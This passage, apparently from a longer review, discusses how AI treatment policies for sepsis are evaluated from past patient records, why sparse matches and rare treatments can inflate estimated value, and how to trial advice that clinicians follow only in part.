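The policy's developers estimated its value by giving more weight to past patients whose treatment resembled its recommendations. Suppose each clinician decision independently has a one-in-three chance of matching the policy. All six decisions in a day would then match for only 1 patient in 729, or about 25 of the 18,143 patients. With so few full matches, a few unusual cases could make a bad policy look good.

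Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?*, tested whether such records contain enough information to learn from. They trained models on data from 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of sepsis would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. Including the treatments patients received in that time barely changed the accuracy of the predictions. If different doses make no visible difference to what happens next, the records can't show which dose is better.

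Park and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have failed to use the treatment data well. They also cite earlier work with a more worrying explanation for some of the AI Clinician's advice. The usual treatments for very ill patients have consistently poor results because the patients are so ill, while a rare treatment can get a high score from a few lucky cases. A policy that picks the highest score may then recommend a dangerous treatment.

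If so, some clinicians were right to reject the advice, and a more persuasive explanation could have harmed patients.

In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025) fit decision trees that predict which treatment clinicians will give a patient, so that each leaf contains patients whom clinicians tend to treat alike. Their policy recommends the most common treatment in the patient's leaf. Another version recommends whichever of the few most common treatments had the best average outcome in that leaf.

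Because the policy stays close to normal practice, the records contain many patients treated as it recommends, so analysts can estimate its value more reliably. Matsson and colleagues estimated that such policies would do better on average than current practice for sepsis and rheumatoid arthritis. The estimates for reinforcement learning policies varied too much to be very useful.

Such a rule would probably surprise the eight clinicians who expected guideline treatment less often. It also can't identify a good treatment that clinicians rarely use. The estimated gains come from past records rather than from clinicians who used the trees, so they carry the usual risk of bias.

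### Testing advice that people follow only in part

A randomised trial could settle whether advice improves outcomes, but Sivaraman and colleagues describe a circular problem in which clinicians won't follow advice that no trial supports, and a trial can't show a benefit unless they follow it. Suppose following a policy completely would raise survival by 4 percentage points, but clinicians change only one decision in ten because of it. If all decisions matter equally, survival rises by 0.4 points, and detecting the improvement takes about 100 times as many patients.

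Partial acceptance also makes the result harder to interpret. If a clinician accepts the fluid recommendation but delays the vasopressor by two hours, the patient receives a treatment that differs from both the policy's recommendation and the clinician's original plan. Recording acceptance only as yes or no would hide this, so Sivaraman and colleagues call for measures that include partial and delayed acceptance.

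They also suggest testing a policy one piece at a time. Developers and medical experts would pick out recommendations for particular kinds of patient, check each one, and introduce them in stages. A treatment summary already divides a rule into such pieces. The hospital could run a trial of the operation in over-60s with severe cartilage loss, and the director could approve the rule for that segment while surgeons continue to decide for everyone else.
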